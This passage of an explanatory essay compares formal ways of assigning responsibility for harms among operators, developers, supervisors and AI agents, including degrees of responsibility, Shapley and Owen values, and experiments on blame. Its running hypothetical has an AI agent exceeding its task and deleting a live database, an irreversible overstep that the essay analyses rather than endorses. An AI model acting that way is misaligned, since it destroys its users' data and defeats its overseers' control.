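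Chockler's 2016 survey of the measure's uses in verification defines *k* as the size of the smallest witness, which is the set of all variables the test fixes, including any held at their actual values. Holding *Q* therefore adds one to *k*, so the agent scores 1/2 without anyone having to judge what is reasonable. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), which extends the score to causes made up of several variables, keeps the original rule and counts only changes.

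Another version fits Halpern's modified definition of causation, under which a party may be only part of a joint cause. It divides 1 by the sum of the sizes of the cause and the witness. The agent's early command is a cause of size 1 with a witness of size 1, which gives 1/2. When the commands are simultaneous, they form a cause of size 2 with an empty witness, so each again gets 1/2. All these versions give the same results for the two elections, the three-party example and the simultaneous commands.

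A score of 1 for the agent's earlier command makes sense if the question is which command removed the data. If the question is about control, 1/2 is a better score, because cancelling that command would have kept the data for only another minute. The developer would presumably prefer 1/2, and the operator, who wrote the script, would prefer 1. Anyone who publishes a degree of responsibility for an incident with a backup cause should therefore state which version they used.

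The definition of causation can also affect the scores. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies several attribution methods to one play of a card game between agents. Changing the method shifts responsibility from one agent to another, by an amount that depends on the definition of causation.

### Why the degrees are not percentages

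A degree between 0 and 1 looks like a percentage, but the parties' degrees need not add up to 1.

| Case | Degrees | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 election | 1 for each of six voters | 6 |
| 11–0 election | 1/6 for each of eleven voters | 11/6 |
| Operator, agent and supervisor | 1 each | 3 |
| Panel, unanimous approval | 1/2 each | 3/2 |
| Two commands landing together | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Agent's command first, counting held variables | 1/2 for the agent, 0 for the script | 1/2 |

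The totals vary because the formula compares each party separately with the others and doesn't divide responsibility among them. Six voters can all be decisive at once, and one voter's score doesn't reduce another's. Halpern warns that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

Degrees of responsibility can't always be treated as shares of a bill, because they don't always add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern imagine that the bottle Suzy and Billy break is worth $100. Suppose each of them owes that amount multiplied by their degree of responsibility. If their rocks hit together and either would have broken the bottle, each has a degree of 1/2 and owes $50. If it takes both rocks to break the bottle, each has a degree of 1, and together they would owe $200. If Suzy's rock hits first and her degree is 1/2, Suzy would owe only $50 and Billy nothing.

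American tort law doesn't match the scores either. Chockler and Halpern note that a defendant usually isn't held less responsible just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money. They also think a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible when his rock arrived second, although his degree of responsibility is 0.

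The unweighted formula can produce only 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so no incident could give an agent a degree of 60 or 75 per cent, however the people and machines shared the work. Dividing each degree by the total produces shares but discards what the degree measured. A winning voter's share would be 1/6 in the 6–5 election and 1/11 in the 11–0 election, which reflects only the number of winning voters. The agent whose command arrived first would get 100 per cent under every version of *k*.

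Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". In their example, someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. A winning voter in the second election might well object that 99 other people voted the same way. To distinguish such cases, Halpern was working at the time on a definition based on the Shapley value, which averages the difference a party makes over all the orders in which the parties could join.

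### Tests of how people assign responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether the score matches people's judgments. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people play ten rounds of a game, each teamed up with three computer players. All four players estimated the number of triangles in a diagram. After learning whether the team had won, the participant rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

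Gerstenberg and Lagnado randomly assigned participants to one of three rules for combining the answers. Under the first, the team lost if the four errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if its least accurate player was off by more than 2. Under the third, it needed at least one exactly correct answer to win. The researchers compared the ratings with three models. In a matching model, a player's responsibility depends on the size of their error. In a counterfactual model, anyone who could have changed the result on their own is fully responsible, and no one else is responsible at all. The third model comes from Chockler and Halpern.

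Suppose the least accurate player determines the result, and the four players are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3. The players off by 4 and 3 exceed the limit, so the team loses. The matching model predicts ratings of 4, 1, 2 and 3. The counterfactual model predicts 0 for everybody, because the team would still lose if only one of the two bad answers were corrected. Chockler and Halpern's formula, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale, predicts 5 for each of those two players and 0 for the others.

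Their formula had a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.42 for the matching model and 0.46 for the counterfactual one. It fit best for 52 of the 69 participants, and the matching model fit best for the other 17. But participants assigned more responsibility for larger errors in cases where the formula treats all errors over the limit alike, and Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a weighted version might do better.

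Every player in that experiment had the same role, so the results could have simpler explanations. People might spread responsibility over everyone who failed, or blame a player less when the others' failures suggest that the task was hard. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, therefore designed a team with unequal roles. It won only if players 3 and 4 both succeeded and at least one of players 1 and 2 did too. In the second experiment, 61 psychology students rated how much player 1, who failed every time, deserved blame for a loss.

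| Players who succeeded | Changes needed to make player 1 decisive | Degree | Mean blame (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| Players 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 6.95 |

The ratings follow the same order as the degrees, although the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 is not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with 83 education students found the same pattern in the first three situations. Blame fell when player 2 succeeded but not when player 3 did, which counts against the idea that people simply divide responsibility among those who failed. The sizes match much less well, because player 1's degree triples between the first and last rows but the blame rises by only about a fifth. These experiments support using the degree to rank people's responsibility, but give little reason to read 1/2 as half as much responsibility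 as 1.

The formula also made one wrong prediction. When all four players failed, it takes two changes to make any of them decisive, so the formula predicts equal blame for all four. Participants in both experiments blamed players 3 and 4 more than players 1 and 2. Zultan and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways a player could become decisive. Player 1 would be decisive only if players 3 and 4 both succeeded. Player 3 would be decisive if player 4 succeeded along with either player 1 or player 2, which gives two ways. The classifier and the humans on the weighted panel differ in the same respect, so people might well hold the classifier more responsible than the formula does.

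Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, propose a model that combines how close a party was to being decisive with how important it seemed before anyone acted. They call this prior importance "criticality", a word Chockler and Halpern used differently. Players 3 and 4 had higher criticality because the team needed both of them to win. They report that a new experiment varying both factors supports the model.

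The experiments show how people judge teammates performing similar tasks, but they don't establish that the measure is right about control. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also assume that participants took all the players to have the same aims and beliefs. That assumption would be hard to make about a software agent and the person supervising it.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether one event can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it can, pointing to ordinary questions such as which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. He acknowledges that most current accounts treat causation as all or nothing.

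Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees base degrees of causation on the NESS test. Roughly, a party's degree grows with the number of sufficient sets to which it is necessary. On the weighted panel, the classifier is necessary to three sufficient sets, which are its vote alone and its vote combined with that of either human. Each human is necessary only to the set of the two human votes. The classifier's degree of causation is therefore well above that of either human.

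Alex Kaiserman denies that causation itself has degrees. He holds that calling an event a cause means it was one of several events that together produced the outcome. If several people surround a tree, it makes no sense to ask which of them surrounded it most. But he allows that some causes contribute more than others. His account suits the three-party example, in which all three parties were necessary for the loss.

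Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* discusses why the question matters for the ethics of war. Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre have argued that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. If causation has no degrees, civilian immunity needs a different defence. So would an operator who admitted to causing a data loss but claimed to have caused only a little of it.

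One objection to degrees is that plausible ways of ranking causes conflict, and nothing settles which is correct. In the panel example, the classifier ties with the humans when one counts changes but ranks above them when one counts routes or votes. A defender can reply that some pairs of causes may not be comparable, while others clearly are. Causes are easiest to compare when the outcome comes in amounts. In the overloaded server example, the agent plainly contributed more traffic than the script. It is harder to divide the deletion of a database among three causes that were each necessary for it.

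Chockler and Halpern's score does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Halpern treats causation as all-or-nothing, and the score adds a count of the changes needed to make each cause decisive. Someone who agrees with Sartorio can still accept that a voter in the 11–0 election was five changes away from being decisive. They cannot accept the further claim that an agent "caused 60 per cent" of a loss, but the score does not support that claim anyway.

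## Dividing a fixed total among the parties with the Shapley value

To say that an agent accounted for 60 per cent of a loss, we need a rule that produces shares adding up to 100 per cent. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Others have since used it to divide the costs of shared resources, and the same arithmetic works for a harm.

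The method switches the parties one at a time from a baseline to what they actually did. In the database example, the baseline has live access closed, the agent keeping to its task and the supervisor ready to stop it, so *O*, *A* and *N* are all 0 and there is no harm. In one order, the operator goes first and opens access, which does nothing to the data. The agent goes next and sends its delete command, but the supervisor cancels it. The data disappear only when the supervisor, going last, stays silent, so the supervisor gets the full 1 and the others get 0. The three parties can go in six orders, and whoever goes last always gets the 1. Each party goes last in two of the six, so each has an average of 1/3.

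On the weighted panel, the AI classifier has two votes, each of the two humans has one, and approval needs two votes. When all three members approve, the Shapley value gives them unequal shares.

| Order | Member whose vote brings the total to two |
|---|---|
| Classifier, human 1, human 2 | Classifier |
| Classifier, human 2, human 1 | Classifier |
| Human 1, classifier, human 2 | Classifier |
| Human 2, classifier, human 1 | Classifier |
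| Human 1, human 2, classifier | Human 2 |
| Human 2, human 1, classifier | Human 1 |

The classifier's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and each human's is 1/6. Chockler and Halpern's unweighted degree gave all three members 1/2. The Shapley value averages over all the orders, so it counts the additional ways the classifier can be decisive. Nobody has to invent weights for the formula, because the voting rule already contains them.

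For *n* parties, the share of party *i* is the sum, over every group *S* that does not include *i*, of

[*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *s* is the number of parties in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the harm when the members of *S* act as they did and everyone else is at their baseline. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. In the database example, the agent's command changes the harm only when *S* contains both the operator and the supervisor. The fraction for that group is 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3, and the command raises the harm from 0 to 1.

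*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out the four standard conditions that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two parties that make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a party that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Linearity: dividing two harms separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing their sum.

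As an example of linearity, suppose the agent's command also caused an outage that no supervisor could have prevented. If the data loss cost $60,000 and the outage cost $20,000, the agent's share is $20,000 for the data loss plus $10,000 for the outage, or $30,000 in total.

None of these conditions depends on how the harm came about. On the night the agent's command landed a minute before the script's, either command alone would have destroyed the data. The formula therefore gives each of them 1/2, although the script's command was not a cause under any version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. A reviewer could avoid this by dividing the harm only among its actual causes, which would assign all of it to the agent. The shares would then depend on which definition of causation the reviewer used, and that choice is disputed.

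### Blame for what a group could have prevented

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. Under an earlier measure by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a person's blame depends on how much they thought a different action would have lowered the chance of harm. Every fisherman therefore scores close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame.

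Friedenberg and Halpern first score each possible group by how far its members could have lowered the chance of harm by coordinating. They multiply the reduction by

(*B* − extra cost)/*B*,

where *B* is a constant that sets how much costs matter, and they use whichever alternative gives the highest score. Fishermen who share no language would find coordination very expensive, so their group blame would be low. The Shapley value then divides the blame of the whole group among its members.

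In the database example, any one party could have prevented the loss. If doing so cost nothing, every group has a blame of 1, and each party's share is again 1/3. The shares change if stopping the agent would have cost the supervisor half of *B*, perhaps because it meant shutting down other work. The supervisor alone then has a blame of 1/2, while any group that includes the operator or the agent still has a blame of 1. The supervisor's share falls to 1/6, and the operator and agent get 5/12 each.

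The measure also depends on beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven in which five members vote no and a bill fails. One of the five thought that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that each person who joined a lobbying effort would add five percentage points to everyone's chance. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. Another had the same beliefs but could have changed her vote more easily, and her blame is 0.120. A third thought lobbying would add only three points per person. This lowers the group's blame to 0.317 but raises hers to 0.079, since her vote matters more when lobbying is less effective.

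Each of these scores is calculated with different beliefs or costs, so they are not parts of one total. To divide a single incident among an operator, a developer and a supervisor, a reviewer would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs and apply it to all three. Friedenberg and Halpern leave that choice open.

Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value with a theorem that Peyton Young published in 1985. It shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency (all the blame is shared out), symmetry (equal parties get equal shares) and strong monotonicity (a party's share does not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises). They acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject efficiency. He compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so that no ingredient has its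 own measurable part of it. His point applies well to the lost database, because the agent alone did not cause the loss of a third of the data. Each party's share is a third only because the shares must add up to 1 and equal parties must get equal shares.

A division like this could still be useful in court. A defendant who has paid the full compensation under joint and several liability may try to recover some of it from the others, and Friedenberg and Halpern expect blameworthiness to matter at that point. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage from each act depended on earlier acts and found that the results fit some existing case law well.

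### Whether a more capable AI should bear more

Some harm might have happened whatever the parties did. Mu and Najib (2026) account for this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, with an example in which two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If neither stops, they crash. Braking would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop the first vehicle and a 0.6 chance of failing to stop the second.

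Their baseline for an absent party is whatever it could have done to make the harm least likely, which here means braking.

| Vehicles that do not brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first vehicle adds 0.48 to the chance of a crash if it is counted first and 0.8 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.64. The second vehicle adds 0.08 if it is counted first and 0.4 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.24. Together they get 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither vehicle, because they might have crashed even if both had braked.

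The first vehicle gets more because it was better able to stop. If *p* is its own chance of failing to stop and *q* is the other vehicle's, its score works out as

½(1 − *p*)(1 + *q*).

With perfect brakes, its score would rise from 0.64 to 0.80. The second vehicle's score would fall from 0.24 to 0.20, although its behavior would be the same.

There is a good argument that a more capable AI should bear a larger share for the same reason, since a party that could easily have prevented a harm had a better opportunity to do so than one that could not. In Mu and Najib's model, the relevant capability is the ability to avoid the harm. An agent that can reliably recognise a live database would get a larger share for deleting one, but skill at writing code would make no difference. Capability that a party uses does not add to its share, so if both vehicles brake and still crash, each scores 0.

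The effect on the other party is harder to justify. An operator who replaced an agent with a more careful one, but left access just as open, could get a smaller share when the new agent made the same mistake. The model also depends on the difference between not braking and braking unsuccessfully, which is often unclear for an AI agent. Suppose the log shows that the agent checked the database name but misread it. The agent's share is large if the reviewer treats this as a failure to check, but smaller or zero if the reviewer treats it as an unsuccessful attempt to avoid the harm.

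In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) raise the related objection that Shapley-based methods may blame whoever contributes more to a shared task. This is a problem if *v* measures the work done, but less of a problem if *v* measures only the harm, because a party can do most of the useful work and still make no difference to the harm.

A more serious problem is that the Shapley value can blame a party more for performing better. Suppose a supervisor can let an agent run or override it, and the results are worth the following amounts.

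| | Agent is careless | Agent is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor lets it run | 0 | 10 |
| Supervisor overrides it | 1 | 2 |

The agent is careless. If the supervisor lets it run, the result is 10 short of the best possible. Correcting the supervisor's choice before the agent's would gain 1, and correcting it after would gain nothing, so the supervisor's share of the shortfall is the average, 0.5. If the supervisor overrides the agent, the shortfall is only 9. Correcting the supervisor's choice before the agent's would then gain nothing, but correcting it after would gain 8. The supervisor's share rises to 4, even though overriding was the right response to this agent.

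Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same effect in a simulation with a similar structure. One program steered through a grid, and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second program could receive less Shapley blame with an inaccurate model of the first than with an accurate one. They also proved that no rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition can avoid this problem in general. A company that used Shapley shares to reward or penalise supervisors could therefore discourage good supervision.

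They compare several rules that do not satisfy efficiency. Marginal contribution scores each party by how much it alone could have improved the result. The Banzhaf index averages a party's contributions over groups instead of orders, weighting every group equally. Average participation, their own proposal, divides the improvement each group could have made equally among its relevant members, then averages over the groups. The table applies these rules to two of the database examples.

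| Rule | Operator, agent and supervisor | Two commands landing together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4 each | 1/2 each |
| Average participation | 1/3 each | 1/6 each |

Average participation also lowers the supervisor's blame for overriding the careless agent, from 2 to 1.5, but it leaves two-thirds of the loss unassigned when the two commands arrive together. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider that an acceptable trade-off, but it would not suit someone who has to divide the whole loss.

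### Redrawing the system

The division into thirds assumes that there are three parties. But an AI agent usually has several components, such as a language model, a program that runs it in a loop and a tool that executes its commands. Suppose the deletion needed all *k* of the agent's components, and each counts as a party. The harm then has *k* + 2 necessary parties, and each gets 1/(*k* + 2). The agent's total share is *k*/(*k* + 2), which is 1/3 if it counts as a single party, 1/2 with two components and 5/6 with ten, although it does the same thing in each case.

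Copying the agent has the opposite effect. Suppose the operator runs *n* copies, all of them send the delete command, and any one command is enough. A copy makes a difference only if the operator and the supervisor have gone before it and no other copy has. The copies therefore receive something only in orders that begin with those two people, which make up

2/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

of all the orders. With ten copies, this is 2/132, or about 1.5 per cent for all of them together. The operator and supervisor get about 49 per cent each.

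An operator can also reduce the agent's share by adding supervisors. If *m* supervisors could each have stopped the agent and none did, the agent's share is 1/(*m* + 2). In the earlier example of 100 engineers with permission to halt the agent, its share would be 1/102.

| Number of components, copies or supervisors | Agent split into necessary components | Agent copied | Supervisors added |
|---|---|---|---|
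| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 1.5% | 8.3% |

The result for copies is partly reasonable, because when ten agents are all trying to delete the database, restraining one of them achieves nothing, while closing access stops them all. But few people would accept that ten agents together bear less responsibility than one agent acting alone. Treating the copies as ten separate parties ignores that, if they run the same model with the same instructions, they will probably make the same mistake, and a single change to the model could correct them all.

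Unlike the Shapley value, Chockler and Halpern's counting degree gives the agent the same score when supervisors are added. Splitting the agent into necessary components doesn't change the score either, because each component is decisive and scores 1, as the whole agent did. Copying the agent does change the score, because a copy becomes decisive only if the other *n* − 1 hold back. Each copy therefore scores 1/*n*, but the copies taken as one variable score 1. With ten copies, each scores 1/10. The corresponding Shapley shares are 1/660 for each copy and 1/3 for the copies as one party.

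Researchers who study payments and voting call these effects false-name manipulation. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers data providers who receive Shapley payments and can register under several names. If *n* providers are all necessary and one of them splits into *k* names, its payment grows by a factor of *nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1). With three providers and ten names, its share grows by a factor of 2.5, from 1/3 to 5/6. The paper also proves that no rule can both give exact Shapley shares to the registered names and always prevent providers from gaining by splitting.

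After an incident, the incentives reverse because nobody wants a larger share of a loss. A developer would prefer to describe the agent as a single party, and an operator would prefer to list its components separately. Experiments would have to test how people rate an AI described to them as two components, because the calculation does not predict this.

Splitting a party can raise or lower its total share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies how far a voter can change its power by dividing its votes among several identities. On the weighted panel, replacing the two-vote classifier with two one-vote classifiers leaves four equal members, and the AI's total share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the action had needed all four votes, the same replacement would have raised the AI's total share from 1/3 to 1/2. A reviewer can't correct for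 splitting with a fixed discount, because the direction of the effect depends on how the parties' actions combine.

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that large voters who split their votes cannot raise their combined Shapley power above twice their proportion of the votes. This limit doesn't help with the lost database, where the parties have no votes to count.

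Another possible defence is to change which orders count. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a "copier attack", in which one player takes part of another's share by copying its work, and recommends counting only orders in which the original goes first. With ten copies of the agent, this would give the first agent the whole 1.5 per cent and the other nine nothing, but the AI's total would not change. Ordering the parties by time would be worse, because if the operator always goes first, the agent second and the supervisor third, the supervisor gets the entire loss.

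### Fixing the groups in advance

The Owen value, introduced by Guillermo Owen in 1977, deals with splitting and copying more directly. The reviewer first sorts the parties into groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains that the calculation then divides the total among the groups, as if each were a single player, and finally divides each group's share among its members.

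If the agent's ten components form one group, there are again three players, so the group gets 1/3 and each component gets 1/30. Ten copies in one group also get 1/3 between them, and putting ten supervisors in one group restores the agent's share to 1/3. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) points out that a group's total always equals the Shapley share it would have as a single player. Dividing a group further therefore cannot change its total.

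Owen's definition rests partly on a condition called symmetry between unions, which gives two groups equal totals if they are interchangeable when each is treated as a single player. This is sensible when a group's members are parts of one machine. It is more debatable when they are ten supervisors who each ignored a separate chance to act, since someone could reasonably think that ten such failures deserve a larger total than one.

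The remedy also requires someone to decide what counts as one AI. Suppose five things had to go wrong: the operator left access open, one developer's agent planned the deletion, a second developer's model carried it out, an AI filter built by the operator failed to block it, and the supervisor stayed silent. The three AI components could form one group, or each company could form a group with everything it supplied.

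| Groups | Combined share of the three AI components |
|---|---|
| No groups | 3/5 |
| All AI components together | 1/3 |
| By company, with an independent supervisor | 5/8 |
| By company, with a supervisor employed by the operator | 7/9 |

The combined share more than doubles between the second and fourth rows, and the supervisor's employment contract alone moves it from 5/8 to 7/9. Grouping by company makes sense for dividing a bill, since companies will pay it, but grouping the AI components together makes more sense for measuring how much of the outcome machines controlled. The Owen value does not determine which grouping is right, but it requires the reviewer to choose one openly. The parties could agree on the groups in advance, as they could with the variables of the causal model.

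### What each party would otherwise have done

Even with the parties fixed, the shares depend on the baselines. In the original calculation, setting *N* to 0 meant that the supervisor would have stopped the agent. If the supervisor had no duty to watch, a reviewer might instead use continued silence as the baseline. Removing the supervisor's conduct then changes nothing, so the supervisor is a null player with a share of 0. The operator and the agent get 1/2 each, and the agent's share rises from 1/3 although its own conduct is the same.

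| Baseline | Operator | Agent | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party would have prevented the loss | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The supervisor had no duty to watch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The supervisor would have had an even chance of stopping the command | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Open access was customary | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Another tool would have sent the same command | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Open access was customary and the supervisor had no duty to watch | 0 | 1 | 0 |

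The events are the same in every row, but the agent's share ranges from 0 to 1. The fifth row matches Amazon's defence that its outage could have happened with any developer tool. If the same were true of the database loss, the agent would bear none of it.

Mu and Najib reduce this freedom by always using the least harmful conduct available to the absent parties. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare what each group did with the best it could have done. Such a baseline leaves less room for argument about custom, but it ignores duties. All 100 engineers who could have halted the agent would get an equal share, whether or not it was their job to watch. If the baseline instead reflects duty, only the on-duty supervisor counts, and the agent's share rises from 1/102 back to 1/3.

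Qi and colleagues instead compare the outcome with that of a system in which humans make all the decisions. They study an AI that decides when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. They call an error avoidable if the human-only system would not have made it, and hold the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases responsible. If the human-only system would have made the same error, they hold the human responsible when the AI passed the case on, and the AI and the designer responsible when it did not. They justify holding the AI and the designer responsible in this last situation, where asking the human would not have changed the result, by arguing that a responsible AI should consider asking for help. That may be a good standard for designers, but it assigns responsibility for an omission that made no difference to the outcome.

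## Instructions and configurations that take effect through the AI

In the three-party example, the agent exceeded its task independently of what the operator did. Operators can also do harm simply by telling an agent what to do. Suppose an operator tells the agent to delete a database, believing it to be a test copy, and the agent deletes it. The database was live. Let *I* = 1 if the operator gives the instruction, *A* = 1 if the agent sends the delete command and *H* = 1 if the data disappear. Then

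*A* = *I*

*H* = *A*.

The data would have survived if either the operator had not given the instruction or the agent had not carried it out. Both acts are but-for causes, so the operator and the agent each have a degree of responsibility of 1. But unlike the parties in the three-party example, they act at different points in a causal chain, so an even-handed rule need not give them equal shares. A reviewer can defend assigning the agent all, half or none of the loss.

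### Three rules for a chain

To apply the Shapley value to a chain, the reviewer has to decide what the agent does when the operator's instruction has been added to the calculation but the agent has not.

Under a fixed-default rule, the agent does nothing until its turn. If the operator goes first, the instruction has no effect until the agent's turn. If the agent goes first, it sends the delete command, as it did in the actual incident, and the data are deleted before the operator gives any instruction. The agent makes the difference in both orders, so its share is 1 and the operator's is 0. This is the ordinary Shapley formula, applied unchanged to a chain.

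Under a normal-response rule, the waiting agent reacts as it usually would. If the operator goes first, the agent obeys and deletes the data at once. If the agent goes first, its command destroys the data as before. Each party makes the difference in one order, so each gets a share of 1/2.

Under a new-contribution rule, each party gets credit only for what earlier events had not already determined. The operator's instruction fully determined the agent's command, so the operator's share is 1 and the agent's is 0.

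Each rule shows something different. The fixed-default rule shows that the operator could have done nothing to the data without the agent. The normal-response rule shows how much the outcome changes when we set each party's conduct and let the effects follow. This is useful to an engineer deciding where to install a block, since a block at either point works. The new-contribution rule shows where the decision to delete the data came from.

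### Contributions that a party did not inherit

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the new-contribution idea. In its opening example, a delay to train A holds up train B, which holds up train C. Train B's total effect on C includes the delay it inherited from A, while its intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B itself added.

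Their other example is a document that three authors write in turn, each adding a section. Each author's intrinsic contribution is their own section. But the last author could have changed all three sections, the middle author two and the first author only one, so by that measure the first author had the least influence. If the first section contains errors, the last author can blame the first for writing them and the middle one for not correcting them. An obedient agent is like the middle author because it passed along a harmful idea without adding one of its own.

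To define the measure, Janzing and colleagues give each variable its own noise term, which holds whatever the variable's listed causes leave unexplained. They then rewrite the outcome in terms of the noise terms alone. If *T* is a set of noise terms we already know, a variable's contribution is

uncertainty about the outcome given *T* − uncertainty given *T* and the variable's own noise term.

Uncertainty can mean variance or entropy. The result depends on what is in *T*, so Janzing and colleagues average it over all orders with the Shapley formula. The obedient agent's equation, *A* = *I*, has no noise term. This leaves nothing further to learn about the agent, so its contribution is zero. They contrast this with "causal Shapley values", a method by Heskes and colleagues that lets the remaining variables respond. That method credits both links in such a chain, as the normal-response rule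 does.

They defend the intrinsic measure with the example of a driver of a bank's money van. The driver could greatly affect the bank's revenue by stealing the cash, but nobody explaining the revenue would mention the driver unless such thefts were reasonably likely. The argument is persuasive for revenue but less persuasive for accidents, where a reviewer often wants to know who could have prevented a rare event.

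The measure also describes variation over many occasions rather than one event, so it can imply that an operator contributes less by giving a harmful instruction more often, which few people would accept. Suppose the operator gives the instruction half the time, and the agent carries it out nine times in ten. Measured by variance, the operator contributes 86 per cent and the agent 14 per cent. If the operator gives the instruction nine times in ten, they contribute 50 per cent each. If the operator always gives it, the operator contributes nothing, because an instruction that never varies adds no uncertainty.

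Each party's contribution also depends on what the causal model includes. If a reviewer leaves the instruction out, the agent gets all the credit for a decision that came from the instruction. If the operator copied the instruction from a vendor's template and the reviewer adds the template to the model, the operator's contribution drops to zero. Janzing and colleagues think a measure of intrinsic contribution has to behave this way, since someone who doesn't know that a document had a first author would wrongly credit the second author with both sections.

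Logs of inputs and outputs may not settle the matter either. Janzing and colleagues describe a message encrypted with a random key. Without the key, the message and the encrypted text look statistically unrelated. The same data fit both a model of the encryption, in which the message accounts for half of the uncertainty about the encrypted text, and a model in which the text is random and the message contributes nothing.

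They conclude that a party's causal impact always depends on which alternatives one compares. Blaming the middle author for the first author's errors assumes that the middle author was allowed to edit them. Likewise, the obedient agent's contribution is zero only if refusing was not an option. A developer who has trained an agent to refuse harmful instructions can hardly argue that the agent had no alternative to obeying.

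### Effects that pass through other agents

Agents often act over many steps, with people responding along the way. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated hospital in which an AI suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly, but the simulation shows that suggesting treatment E would have led to a better result. That may be only because suggesting E would have prompted the clinician to act differently, and E itself may not be the better treatment.

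To isolate the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

- The AI suggests E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- The AI suggests C, as it actually did.
- The AI makes all its actual suggestions, but the clinician acts as in the version where it suggested E.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the last two versions. The clinician's actions come from a version in which the AI also reacts to the clinician, because holding the AI's later suggestions fixed while working out the clinician's response would leave out how the two respond to each other.

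In the deleted database case, we can keep the operator's instruction but have the agent act as if it had never received it. The data then survive, as they would have without the instruction, so the instruction's whole effect passed through the agent. This describes the effect's route but doesn't assign the agent a share of responsibility, because an effect can pass entirely through an agent that did only what it was told. Triantafyllou, Radanovic and a colleague had already compared ways of grading responsibility in a card game, and the 2023 paper suggests adapting such methods to account for causes that work through other agents.

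*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's effect into parts. In one simulated case, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an estimated 82 per cent chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6 per cent comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent from changes in the patient's condition. The paper then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part between the AI and the clinician.

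They suggest that this could refine judgments of blame. If nobody could expect the clinician to predict the AI's responses, the clinician would receive 73.5 per cent of the blame for the action instead of all of it. The other 26.5 per cent is the part of the effect that would have passed through the AI. The AI does not necessarily deserve that share of the blame, and it may be that nobody does.

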